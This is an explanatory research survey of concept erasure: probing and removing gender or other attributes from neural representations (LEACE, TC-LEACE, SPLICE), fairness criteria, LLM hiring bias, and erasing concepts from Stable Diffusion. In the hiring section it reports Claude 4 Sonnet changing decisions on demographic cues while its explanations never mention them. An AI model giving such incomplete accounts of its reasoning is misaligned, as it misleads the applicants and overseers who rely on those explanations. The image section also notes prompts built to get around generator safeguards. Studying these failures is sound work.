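If the code is independent of the concept Z, the information it contains about the representation X is H(X | Z) − H(X | code, Z). When the decoder reconstructs X exactly, the second term is zero and the code keeps the maximum, H(X | Z). Obliviator's method of preserving information has no such link to this maximum, because two variables can have a high HSIC without sharing much information.

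These guarantees apply to a network that meets the conditions, and training may not produce one. The theory also assumes that each vector combines the concept with other information that is independent of it. This can't be exactly true of the biographies, because some occupations employ mostly women and others mostly men.

To see what happens when the assumption fails, Simai and colleagues built artificial data from three hidden factors and tied one of them more and more closely to a concept with four values. A nonlinear probe's accuracy on the concept stayed near 25% throughout, which is the level expected from guessing. The two unrelated factors remained almost fully recoverable, while the related one gradually became harder to recover.

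They then compared the autoencoder with Obliviator on the biographies. Their main probe was a network with five hidden layers of 128 units. They trained it three times from different starting points and counted the highest gender accuracy as the leakage. A separate network of the same design predicted occupation. The table gives occupation accuracy at roughly equal leakage, and the ranges cover Obliviator with and without occupation labels:

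| Model that produced the vectors | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Before any edit, a probe for gender scored at least 99.4% on BERT, DeepSeek and LLaMA, and occupation accuracy was 80.5%, 84.8% and 83.4%, respectively. Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.7%.

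The autoencoder did better in every row, although it never used occupation labels. It also trained on BERT's vectors in about 9 minutes, compared with a projected 25 for Obliviator. But its result in the LLaMA row is still nine points above guessing, which is far from full erasure. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for every method, so all the results look somewhat better than a typical run would.

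INLP, kSAL, FaRM, KRaM and LEOPARD either leaked much more gender information on BERT's vectors or lost much more occupation accuracy. The comparison did not include MANCE. Avitan and colleagues used different settings and a limit on damage to other concepts, so their results can't be added to the table.

### What a failed probe proves

Different probes can give different results even on the same vectors. Simai and colleagues tested their codes with three more kinds of classifier: a network with four hidden layers, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an example based on the examples most similar to it. On the biographies, these classifiers scored 55.6%, 54.3% and 56.8% for gender, respectively.

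The differences were larger when the target was dialect, in a set of tweets where the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. The network reached 52.9%, the support vector machine 56.0% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for guessing. Testing with the network alone would have revealed less than half of the leakage detected with the nearest-neighbour classifier, the simplest method.

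The amount of data matters too. Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence directly, without training a classifier. They computed the HSIC between the codes and the dialect labels on held-out tweets, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see what values chance would produce. If the codes were independent of dialect, the test would wrongly detect a dependence in about one sample out of 20. These are the detections in 20 separate samples:

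| Dataset and vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions, unedited BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mentions, autoencoder | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Sentiment, unedited BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sentiment, autoencoder | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The erasure looked perfect when tested on 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000, the test found a dependence between the codes and dialect in at least half of the samples. The remaining dependence is weak.

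A probe can also miss information that the edit has only rearranged. An invertible edit cannot reduce mutual information, because anyone who knows the edit can reverse it. Saillenfest and Lemberger criticise FaRM and KRaM for learning invertible functions, which become nearly irreversible only as training proceeds.

Simai and colleagues show in an experiment on toxic prompts that a probe can miss information that remains after erasure. They tested MiMiC, which changes vectors so that the means and covariances of two groups match. A fresh probe detected toxicity in the edited vectors with 71.3% accuracy. After the researchers inverted the edit, a new probe scored 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited vectors. The inversion made the toxicity easier for a probe to detect without adding any information. Their own method, which compresses each vector into a shorter code and has no inverse, had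 a leakage of 77.1%, so MiMiC would have looked like the better eraser on the first test alone.

*LEACE* (2023) raises the more basic difficulty that a representation may encode information in a way no feasible test can find. Suppose a vector contains 100 random bits, and a person belongs to group 1 if an odd number of 50 particular bits are 1. Any 49 of those bits reveal nothing about the group, and the groups' means are equal. A network trained in the usual way would probably do no better than guessing, even though the mutual information between the vector and the group is a full bit. Someone who suspected this scheme could find the 50 bits by solving a system of equations. If the information were encrypted, even someone who knew the scheme could not recover it without the key.

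Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a code by accident, because the later layers would have to learn to decode it and would face the same difficulty as the probe. The problem is therefore less worrying for a fixed occupation classifier, provided that the failed probes were at least as capable as the classifier and had enough data. It is more worrying if the vectors are published, because anyone who downloads them can train a larger classifier on more data or try to invert the edit, and these attempts might succeed where earlier probes failed.

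## Whether erasing gender makes decisions less biased

An applicant gains little from the fact that a probe can't find her gender in a vector. What matters to her is whether the occupation classifier makes more mistakes about women than about men. *LEACE* reports a test of this on the biographies. BERT turned each biography into a vector, LEACE removed gender from the vectors, and a logistic regression predicted occupation from them. The paper combines the true-positive-rate gaps of all occupations into one number by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Two occupations with gaps of 0 and 0.28, for example, would give 0.198, the figure before erasure:

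| Vectors and classifier | Occupation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| LEACE, before refitting the classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| LEACE, after refitting the classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The paper doesn't make clear which classifier produced the second row, but it was presumably trained on the unedited vectors, since the paper reports refitting as a separate step. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting then recovered 0.8 of the two lost points of accuracy but undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. A recruiter who trains a new classifier on the edited vectors would probably get results like those in the third row.

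### Why refitting brings back the gap

The gap compares women and men within one occupation, whereas LEACE makes the average vector the same for women and men across all occupations. A difference among nurses alone hardly affects those averages. Suppose 5% of the women are nurses, and one number in the vector is 1 for female nurses and 0 for everyone else. That number then averages 0.05 for women and 0 for men. LEACE only has to close that difference of 0.05, so female nurses will still score roughly 0.95 higher than male nurses.

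A classifier trained on unedited vectors can use gender as a clue, because most nurses are women. LEACE removes this clue, and if the classifier's weights stay the same, nothing replaces it. Refitting increases the weights on other features that still identify nurses, some of which fit the female majority better than the male minority. *LEACE* doesn't explain the rebound, so this account is an inference, but it would explain why accuracy and the gap rose together.

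Another eraser that removed the same directions would probably not have helped, given the theorem of Holstege and colleagues on retrained classifiers.

### What occupation alone reveals

Occupation is evidence of a person's gender, no matter how thoroughly gender has been erased from the vector. He et al. use *imputation* to mean guessing a concept, such as gender, from the task label, such as occupation. They use *conditional leakage* to mean what the representation reveals about the concept among people with the same task label.

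Take equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, with women making up 90% of the nurses and 10% of the surgeons. Someone who knows only occupations ranks every nurse as more likely to be a woman than any surgeon. For a randomly chosen woman and man:

- The woman is a nurse and the man a surgeon in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, and the ranking is right.
- Both have the same occupation in 18% of cases, and a coin toss is right half the time.
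- The woman is a surgeon and the man a nurse in the other 1%, and the ranking is wrong.

The AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. This calculation uses no biography or vector. In general, the AUC is 1/2 + |β|/2, where β is the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are nurses. In this example, β is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

If a vector contains no information about gender beyond what occupation provides, no probe can exceed this ceiling. An AUC of 0.95 would therefore prove conditional leakage, but an AUC of 0.85 would leave the question open, since the probe might rank people badly across occupations and still separate women from men within each one. To measure conditional leakage directly, He and colleagues give the probe the task label and compute its AUC only from pairs of people who share that label.

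### Why one edit cannot meet both goals

Global linear guardedness requires the average woman to equal the average man. The task-conditional version requires the average female nurse to equal the average male nurse, and likewise for surgeons. He and colleagues prove that when concept and task are correlated, a representation can satisfy both only if its linear task signal is gone. With the nurses and surgeons, the proof takes three steps:

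1. Suppose some linear score has the same average, n, for female and male nurses, and the same average, s, for female and male surgeons.
2. The women's overall average is then 0.9n + 0.1s, and the men's is 0.1n + 0.9s.
3. Global guardedness requires these to be equal, so 0.8(n − s) = 0 and n = s. The score no longer separates the average nurse from the average surgeon.

A stronger eraser doesn't resolve this conflict. He et al. show that when occupation and gender are correlated, a vector that is independent of gender but still informative about occupation must reveal something about gender among people with the same occupation. If the two are uncorrelated, one edit can remove gender information both overall and within each occupation, but doing the first doesn't guarantee the second. For example, suppose occupation and gender are independent coin tosses and the vector records only whether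 they match. The vector alone reveals nothing about gender, but anyone who also knows the occupation can work out the gender.

This drawback is easiest to see with numbers. In this example, the first number in each vector is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, plus random noise with a standard deviation of one. The second is 1 for women and −1 for men. The table shows the nurses' average vectors under several edits, and the share of nurses whom a newly trained logistic regression labels correctly after each one. The next sections describe two of these edits. The surgeons mirror the nurses, with the genders swapped.

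| Edit | Average female nurse | Average male nurse | Female nurses found | Male nurses found | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 98% | 46% | 93% |
| LEACE | (0.2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 58% | 96% | 62% |
| SPLICE | (0.56, 0.44) | (5, 4) | 58% | 96% | 62% |
| Task-conditional LEACE | (1, 0.4) | (1, 0.4) | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Without an edit, the classifier uses gender as a shortcut and misses most of the male nurses. LEACE makes the overall averages for women and men equal by subtracting 0.8 from every woman's first number and adding 0.8 to every man's. This compensates for most women here being nurses, but it moves female nurses towards the surgeons and male nurses away from them. The true-positive-rate gap for women changes from +52 percentage points to −38.

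With 28 occupations, this forced shift should be much smaller. When nurses are 5% of the women and 1% of the men, β is only 0.04. The rebound on the biographies therefore has more to do with differences LEACE leaves in place than with those it creates.

### SPLICE: keeping the covariance with the task

One method, SPLICE (SPLINCE in later papers), counters the loss of task information by preserving the covariance with the task label. In the table, it restores the average nurse's first number to its value before the edit, 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 = 1. But it does this by stretching what LEACE left, which also increases the distance between female and male nurses. He and colleagues point out that SPLICE must leave conditional leakage whenever concept and task are correlated, because it is designed to keep the task signal.

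Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE in a setting where it should have an advantage. They trained classifiers, with a penalty on large weights, to tell professors from other people. They varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being male in the training data, but kept the two unrelated in the test data. As the correlation grew, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the combination of gender and occupation that was classified least accurately.

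They also edited the last layer of three Llama language models without retraining anything. The models continued phrases such as "the plumber wanted that", and the team measured how much more likely "he" was than "she" as the next word. The aim was to remove the effect of stereotypes (plumbers are men) and keep the effect of facts (a waiter is a man, a waitress is not). A one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0. After any of the three edits the factor was 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means no effect. The edits differed in the factor for factual gender:

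| Model | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE retained the most factual gender in every model, but it exceeded the original level by more than half in the two older models and fell short of it in the third. Preserving the covariance exactly evidently doesn't preserve the model's behaviour. The method causes a similar exaggeration when it edits the pixels of face photographs to remove smiles and preserve glasses. It tends to darken the area around the eyes of people who wear glasses and lighten it for people who don't. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE can distort vectors and sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

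### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues instead aim to remove gender differences within each occupation. Their method, TC-LEACE, computes the covariance between the vector and the concept separately for each task label, here once among nurses and once among surgeons. It then removes both directions with the same whitening procedure as LEACE. Fitting it requires people labeled for both gender and occupation, but the resulting single formula applies to everyone and needs neither label. In the example, it gives female and male nurses the same average vector and leaves the first number unchanged. A probe can still use occupation to guess gender, which the method allows by design.

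Their main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, a collapse of the lung caused by air around it. The concept was the presence of a chest tube, which drains that air and so reveals a patient's treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a pneumothorax, which makes β about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling 0.886. These are the AUCs on new patients for vectors from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays:

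| Measure | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the best attack using only the vector stayed below the ceiling. An auditor who relied on those two checks would have approved the vectors, but an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771. The auditor would also have preferred LEACE to TC-LEACE for its lower score (0.804 versus 0.857), even though the two leaked about equally within each diagnosis.

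The linear pneumothorax classifier lost 0.176 after LEACE and only 0.042 after TC-LEACE. As in the nurse example, LEACE reversed the original bias. The unedited classifier distinguished treated cases from healthy images better than it did untreated cases, and after LEACE it did so worse. TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on images without a tube (0.854 against 0.808), so its advantage doesn't come only from using tubes as a shortcut. Neither method stopped nonlinear attackers.

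Some of the linear leakage within each diagnosis came from fitting the erasers on a limited sample. To isolate the rest, He and colleagues fitted both erasers on the same vectors they attacked. A logistic regression given the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. A third method, much like Oracle LEACE, subtracts from each vector the part that the tube label predicts. It did worse than no edit, raising a nonlinear attacker's AUC within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142.

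The case for TC-LEACE is weaker on ordinary faces. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in the CelebA photographs with four image networks. LEACE left 92% to 97% of the conditional leakage, measured as the AUC's excess over 0.5. TC-LEACE lowered the part of the task loss that comes from comparing people with different values of the concept from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for twelve tests. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, so there was little loss to avoid. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss in the most strongly correlated third of pairs, but did slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one.

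### Language models that screen job applicants

In the experiments described so far, a classifier predicts a recorded label. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instead studied language models that decide whom to interview. They gave the models real résumés from information technology, changing only the name and pronouns to make each candidate appear Black or white and female or male. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

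With short prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps in interview rates were at most about two percentage points. The team then added realistic details, such as Meta's description of its company culture or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared in both open models and commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. The models' written reasoning didn't help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic cues changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

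Karvonen and Marks then edited four open models internally, at every layer and every token. For each layer and attribute:

1. Run a separate set of artificial texts about people through the model, and subtract one group's average vector from the other's.
2. Divide each number in the difference by that number's standard deviation, and scale the result to a direction u of length one.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u.
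4. During screening, replace each vector v with v − (v·u − b)u, which moves its position along u to the midpoint.

Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The method resembles concept scrubbing, but it doesn't guarantee linear guardedness. For example, if the group means differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, u points along (1, 0.5). Removing that direction leaves a difference of (−0.2, 0.4), so a linear probe could still detect the attribute.

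The edit nevertheless changed the decisions. The gaps usually fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, even though the directions came from texts unlike the résumés. The edit also worked when the only racial cue was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. This is good evidence that the models were using the edited directions.

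The cost varied by model. The first column below gives the change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the others give the average share of candidates accepted with realistic prompts:

| Model | Change in MMLU score (points) | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
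| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain the whole increase for Gemma-3 12B. Even if the model had race and gender gaps of 12 points each, raising every candidate to the rate for Black women would lift the average by about 12 points, but it rose by 13.5. The edit apparently made that model more lenient in general. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust for this.

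The prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and the study covered only two races and two genders. The reported gap is also a net figure. If changing the name turned ten rejections into acceptances and ten acceptances into rejections, the gap would be zero even though twenty decisions depended on the name.

### Which kind of fairness each edit serves

Researchers who report less bias may be using different criteria. *Demographic parity* requires that equal shares of women and men receive a given decision. A vector fully independent of gender would ensure this for any classifier. Linear guardedness ensures only that every linear classifier has the same average score for both groups, which *LEACE* calls statistical parity. The shares can still differ widely. Without the noise in the nurse example, LEACE gives every nurse a positive score and every surgeon a negative one. A cut-off at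 zero then labels 90% of the women and 10% of the men as nurses, although both groups have an average score of zero.

*Equalised odds* requires a classifier to treat women and men with the same true label equally. Female and male nurses must be labelled "nurse" at the same rate, and female and male surgeons must also be wrongly labelled "nurse" at the same rate. The true-positive-rate gap measures the first requirement. He and colleagues describe task-conditional guardedness as the linear counterpart of equalised odds, so TC-LEACE is the edit designed for this criterion. SPLICE is not designed for it, but Holstege and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, a related measure that also separates each combination of gender and occupation.

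A perfect occupation classifier satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity whenever women and men hold different jobs. Equalised odds seems the better standard for identifying someone's current occupation, because satisfying demographic parity would require misclassifying some people on purpose. The choice is harder if the labels record whom a company hired in the past, because a classifier could then satisfy equalised odds by repeating the company's discrimination. Checking for demographic parity would at least expose it.

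The hiring study uses a third, *counterfactual* criterion, under which changing only the name should not change the decision. Both groups have identical résumés, so the conflict over correlated labels doesn't arise. But passing this test doesn't show that a model is fair to real female and male applicants, whose résumés may differ in ways that it unfairly rewards or penalises.

### The case for keeping gender on record

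Erasing gender from the vectors usually requires keeping it in the records, because a company needs gender labels to fit an eraser and to measure the result. On the biographies, refitting raised the gap from 0.084 to 0.158 while accuracy improved, so nobody could have noticed the larger gap without those labels.

This is harder with small groups. The X-ray study had only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax for fitting each eraser, too few to estimate a direction well in 768 dimensions. This was also the group in which a linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. A company with few male nurses would face the same problem if it kept gender labels for only a small sample of applicants.

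Group information can also help to correct decisions. In the nurse example, after LEACE, the classifier identifies 58% of the female nurses and 96% of the male ones with a single cut-off at zero. With cut-offs of −0.8 for women and 0.8 for men, it would identify 84% of both. Separate cut-offs require knowing each person's gender when deciding, and discrimination law may forbid them. Auditing is easier to defend because the company can store the gender labels separately and never show them to the classifier.

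In medicine, a patient's race or sex may be relevant to the task. He and colleagues warn that erasing either one globally from medical vectors also suppresses real differences between groups in how common a disease is. A linear classifier would then be worse at distinguishing sick patients in the group where the disease is more common from healthy patients in the other.

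## Negative guidance: training an image generator to avoid a concept

An occupation classifier passes all its information about a person through one vector, which an eraser can edit. Stable Diffusion has no single vector to edit, because the prompt enters at every step through many cross-attention layers. But every step ends in a noise prediction, which an eraser can target instead. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), introduced by Gandikota and colleagues, retrains the model so that a prompt for the unwanted concept produces noise predictions that steer the image away from it. This reverses a technique that developers already used to make images follow their prompts more closely.

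### Classifier-free guidance

Write ε(x, c) for the noise that the model predicts in a half-finished image x when the prompt is c, and ε(x) for its prediction without a prompt. One network can make both predictions because its developers replace the caption with an empty string in some of the training examples, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains. The standard way to combine them comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*:

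ε̃ = ε(x) + α[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

The number α is the *guidance scale*. At 0 the model ignores the prompt, at 1 it uses the prompted prediction unchanged, and above 1 it exaggerates whatever the prompt adds. Stronger guidance makes images match the prompt better but vary less, according to *Generative Models* (2026).

This example uses two numbers, though real predictions contain thousands. If ε(x) is (0.2, 0.1) and ε(x, c) is (0.5, −0.1), the prompt adds (0.3, −0.2). At α = 7.5, the scale that Gandikota and colleagues used for most of their tests, the guided prediction is (0.2, 0.1) + 7.5 × (0.3, −0.2) = (2.45, −1.4).

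An older method, classifier guidance, trained a separate image classifier and followed its gradient towards images that fit the prompt. The formula above needs no such classifier because the difference between the two predictions already does its job. A noise prediction is proportional to −∇log P(x), so it points towards less probable images, and subtracting it makes the image more probable. By Bayes' rule, P(c|x) = P(x|c)P(c)/P(x), which gives

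∇log P(c|x) = ∇log P(x|c) − ∇log P(x).

The left side is what a classifier would supply, and the right side is, up to a constant factor, the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions.

### Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's text encoder handles negation badly. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, give the example "A gentleman with a cane from the 1800s without a mustache", which almost always produces a man with a mustache. Users therefore type "a mustache" into a separate field, the *negative prompt*. The usual implementation puts the prediction for the negative prompt n where the unprompted prediction was, and p is the ordinary prompt:

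ε̃ = ε(x, n) + α[ε(x, p) − ε(x, n)]

*Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness in this formula. The push away from n depends on the difference between the two predictions, so it shrinks as they become more alike. If both are (0.5, −0.1), the result is (0.5, −0.1) at any guidance scale, and the model draws what the user wanted to avoid. This can happen even if the prompt doesn't name the concept. The paper reports that prompts designed to get around such protections kept the two predictions closer together throughout generation than ordinary prompts did. Jain and colleagues replace the formula's first term with ε(x), so that when the difference vanishes, the result is the model's unprompted prediction, (0.2, 0.1) in the example.

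A negative prompt also requires the user to foresee the problem. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) showed that Stable Diffusion can produce offensive images from prompts that mention nothing offensive. Its method adds a third prediction at each step, based on a fixed description of unsafe content that includes hate, violence and nudity, and steers the image away from that prediction. Koulischer and colleagues explain that this steering applies only where the prediction for the unsafe description overlaps with the one for the user's prompt. Its strength can also vary across the image, so the method can change one region and leave the rest alone.

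Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion both work only during sampling, the process of generating an image. A company that hosts a model can enforce them, but anyone who downloads the weights can delete the extra term.

### Deriving the ESD target

ESD builds the push into the weights. Gandikota and colleagues start by making each image less probable the more strongly it suggests the concept c:

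P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

The exponent η sets how strongly the generator avoids the concept. Suppose two images are equally probable, but the first has an 80% chance of counting as the concept and the second has a 20% chance. At η = 1, dividing their probabilities by 0.8 and 0.2 makes the second image four times as probable as the first. At η = 3, it becomes 64 times as probable.

Four steps turn this into a target for the noise prediction:

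1. Take logarithms, which gives log P(x) − η log P(c|x) plus a constant.
2. Use Bayes' rule to replace log P(c|x) with log P(x|c) + log P(c) − log P(x).
3. Take the gradient with respect to x. The constant and log P(c) disappear, leaving ∇log P(x) − η[∇log P(x|c) − ∇log P(x)].
4. Replace each gradient with the matching noise prediction.

The result is

ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)],

which is the formula for classifier-free guidance with −η in place of α. The fourth step is looser than the others. The first three apply to finished images, but the model predicts noise in half-finished ones, and adding noise to a reweighted set of images gives a different result from reweighting the noisy images. The target is therefore best seen as a well-motivated heuristic.

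With the numbers used earlier, the target at η = 1 is (0.2, 0.1) − (0.3, −0.2) = (−0.1, 0.3). At η = 3 it is (−0.7, 0.7).

When someone later asks the edited model for the concept, classifier-free guidance still applies and amplifies the push. If the unprompted prediction hasn't changed, the guided prediction is

ε(x) − αη[ε(x, c) − ε(x)],

where ε still refers to the original model. A guidance scale of 7.5 makes the push 7.5 times as large as the one the model learned:

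| Model | Prediction when prompted with c | Guided prediction, α = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, −0.1) | (2.45, −1.4) |
| Edited, η = 0 | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Edited, η = 1 | (−0.1, 0.3) | (−2.05, 1.6) |
| Edited, η = 3 | (−0.7, 0.7) | (−6.55, 4.6) |

At η = 0, the model makes the same prediction for the concept's name as for an empty prompt, so guidance has no difference to amplify. In practice, the unprompted prediction may also shift slightly, because ESD's training objective has no term that keeps it fixed.

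### Training, and which weights to change

ESD needs the name of the concept but no images. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy:

1. Prompt the copy in training with the concept, for example "Van Gogh", and stop partway through generation to get a half-finished image x.
2. Run the frozen model on x twice, once with the prompt and once without.
3. Combine the two predictions into the target.
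4. Adjust the copy in training so that its prediction for x, with the prompt, moves closer to the target.

Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times, with one image each time.

The effect depends on which weights the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes all the other layers in the noise-predicting network. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed some features of other painters' styles, while ESD-x mostly affected prompts that contained his name. The team therefore recommends ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears in images even when the prompt doesn't mention it. On a set of prompts associated with sexual images, the original model produced inappropriate images 35% of the time. At η = 3, ESD-x reduced this to 23% and ESD-u to 12%.

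ESD-x does more than filter out specific words, though. The team erased five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", each in a separate model, and then asked each model for the Eiffel Tower by name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in an average of 38 of 100 from the edited models. The edit evidently spread to a name that was not used in training, but the tower still appeared almost half as often as before.

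The method can also erase a single picture, in which case training starts from a noisy copy of the real image instead of one the model generated. Erasing *Starry Night* this way had little effect on Van Gogh's broader style, but erasing several artworks at once began to damage other famous artworks that the model had memorised.

### What the 2023 experiments found

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small model by 2026 standards. To test style removal, the team chose four modern artists and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*, all of which people had reportedly imitated with Stable Diffusion. Thirteen participants saw five genuine works by an artist next to one further image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. The last column covers images in an artist's style from models that had erased someone else:

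| Source of the image | This artist erased | Another artist erased |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 1.12 | 2.92 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 | 2.44 |

For comparison, the artists' real works scored only 3.85, the unedited model's imitations 3.21, and real works by similar artists 3.16. ESD-x removed the most style and did the least harm to imitations of other artists, although the ratings of those imitations still fell from 3.21 to 2.92. The ratings don't measure what replaced the style, since any picture that looks nothing like the artist's work, including a photograph or a bad painting, should score close to 1.

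Gandikota and colleagues erased "nudity" with ESD-u at η = 1 and generated one image for each of the 4,703 prompts that came with *Safe Latent Diffusion*. A nudity detector flagged 134 images, 83% fewer than the 796 it flagged for the original model. ESD also beat Safe Latent Diffusion by this measure, but the results on the sexual prompts just mentioned were less clear-cut. ESD-u left 16% of those images inappropriate at η = 1 and 8% at η = 10, while Safe Latent Diffusion left 14% at its medium setting and 6% at its strongest. The paper's abstract fairly describes the two methods as comparable.

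Whole objects were harder. The team trained ten ESD-u models, each of which erased one type of object, then generated 500 images of each type and checked them with an image classifier. These are the shares that it recognised:

| Erased object | That object, before | That object, after | Other nine, before | Other nine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 75.8% | 49.4% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 77.4% | 51.5% |
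| Parachute | 98.0% | 23.8% | 76.0% | 65.4% |
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 78.7% | 71.6% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% |

Erasing "church" removed crosses but often left the building, and erasing "parachute" removed the ribs of the canopy but often left the parachute. Church was the least thoroughly erased object, and erasing it did the least damage to the others, while French horn was the most thoroughly erased and erasing it did the most. Erasing a single object did substantial damage to unrelated ones, which lost 15 points on average.

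A larger η makes the trade-off worse. The team erased nudity at three strengths and measured how often the classifier still recognised the ten types of object:

| η | Nudity erased | Loss of object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 3 doubles the damage for five more points of erasure, and raising it from 3 to 10 does much more damage for another four. Image quality also worsens between η = 1 and η = 3. The usual measure is FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. FID was 14.5 for the original model, 13.7 at η = 1 and 17.3 at η = 3. The team suggests that the small improvement at η = 1 arose because the comparison photographs contain no nudity.

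Gandikota and colleagues claim that ESD removes a concept permanently and that even a user with the weights can't get around it. Such a user indeed has no filter or extra term to delete. But ESD trains the model to steer away from the concept (*avoidance*), and the experiments used ordinary prompts, which can't show whether the model has also lost the ability to generate it (*removal*).

### Why a fixed push goes wrong

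Classifier-free guidance pulls hardest on images that are far from fitting the prompt, which makes sense when the goal is to match it. Koulischer and colleagues object that reversing the sign to avoid a concept produces a push that is strongest on images unrelated to the concept and may be weak on images that show it.

A small example makes this concrete. Suppose an image is a single number x, and that all images follow a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A fifth of them show the concept, and these have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the push on x at three points. Negative numbers are pushes to the left, away from the concept:

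| x | Chance that x shows the concept | Fixed push, η = 1 | Dynamic push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | −0.5 | −0.97 |
| 0 | 5% | −2 | −0.11 |
| −4 | almost 0 | −5 | almost 0 |

At x = −4, the unguided model would pull the image back towards 0 with a strength of 1. The fixed push is stronger than that pull and keeps growing further out, so images drift away without limit. The formula for P_new has the same flaw. If two images are otherwise equally probable, one with a 0.01% chance of showing the concept becomes ten times as probable as one with a 0.1% chance, though neither is likely to show it. In this example, the total probability is infinite, so the probabilities can't add up to one.

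The last column shows the remedy that Koulischer and colleagues propose, *dynamic negative guidance*. Instead of dividing by P(c|x), they multiply by 1 − P(c|x), the chance that the image does not show the concept. The gradient then contains the same difference between predictions as before, but with a changing scale:

λ = λ₀ p / (1 − p), where p = P(c|x)

The constant λ₀ is 1 in the table. The push disappears when p is close to zero and grows very large as p approaches one.

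The method estimates p at every step, starting from a low value. It compares each new half-finished image with two predictions of it, one made with the unwanted concept as the prompt and one without. The estimate rises if the image is closer to the first prediction and falls if it is closer to the second. This adds little computation and requires no training.

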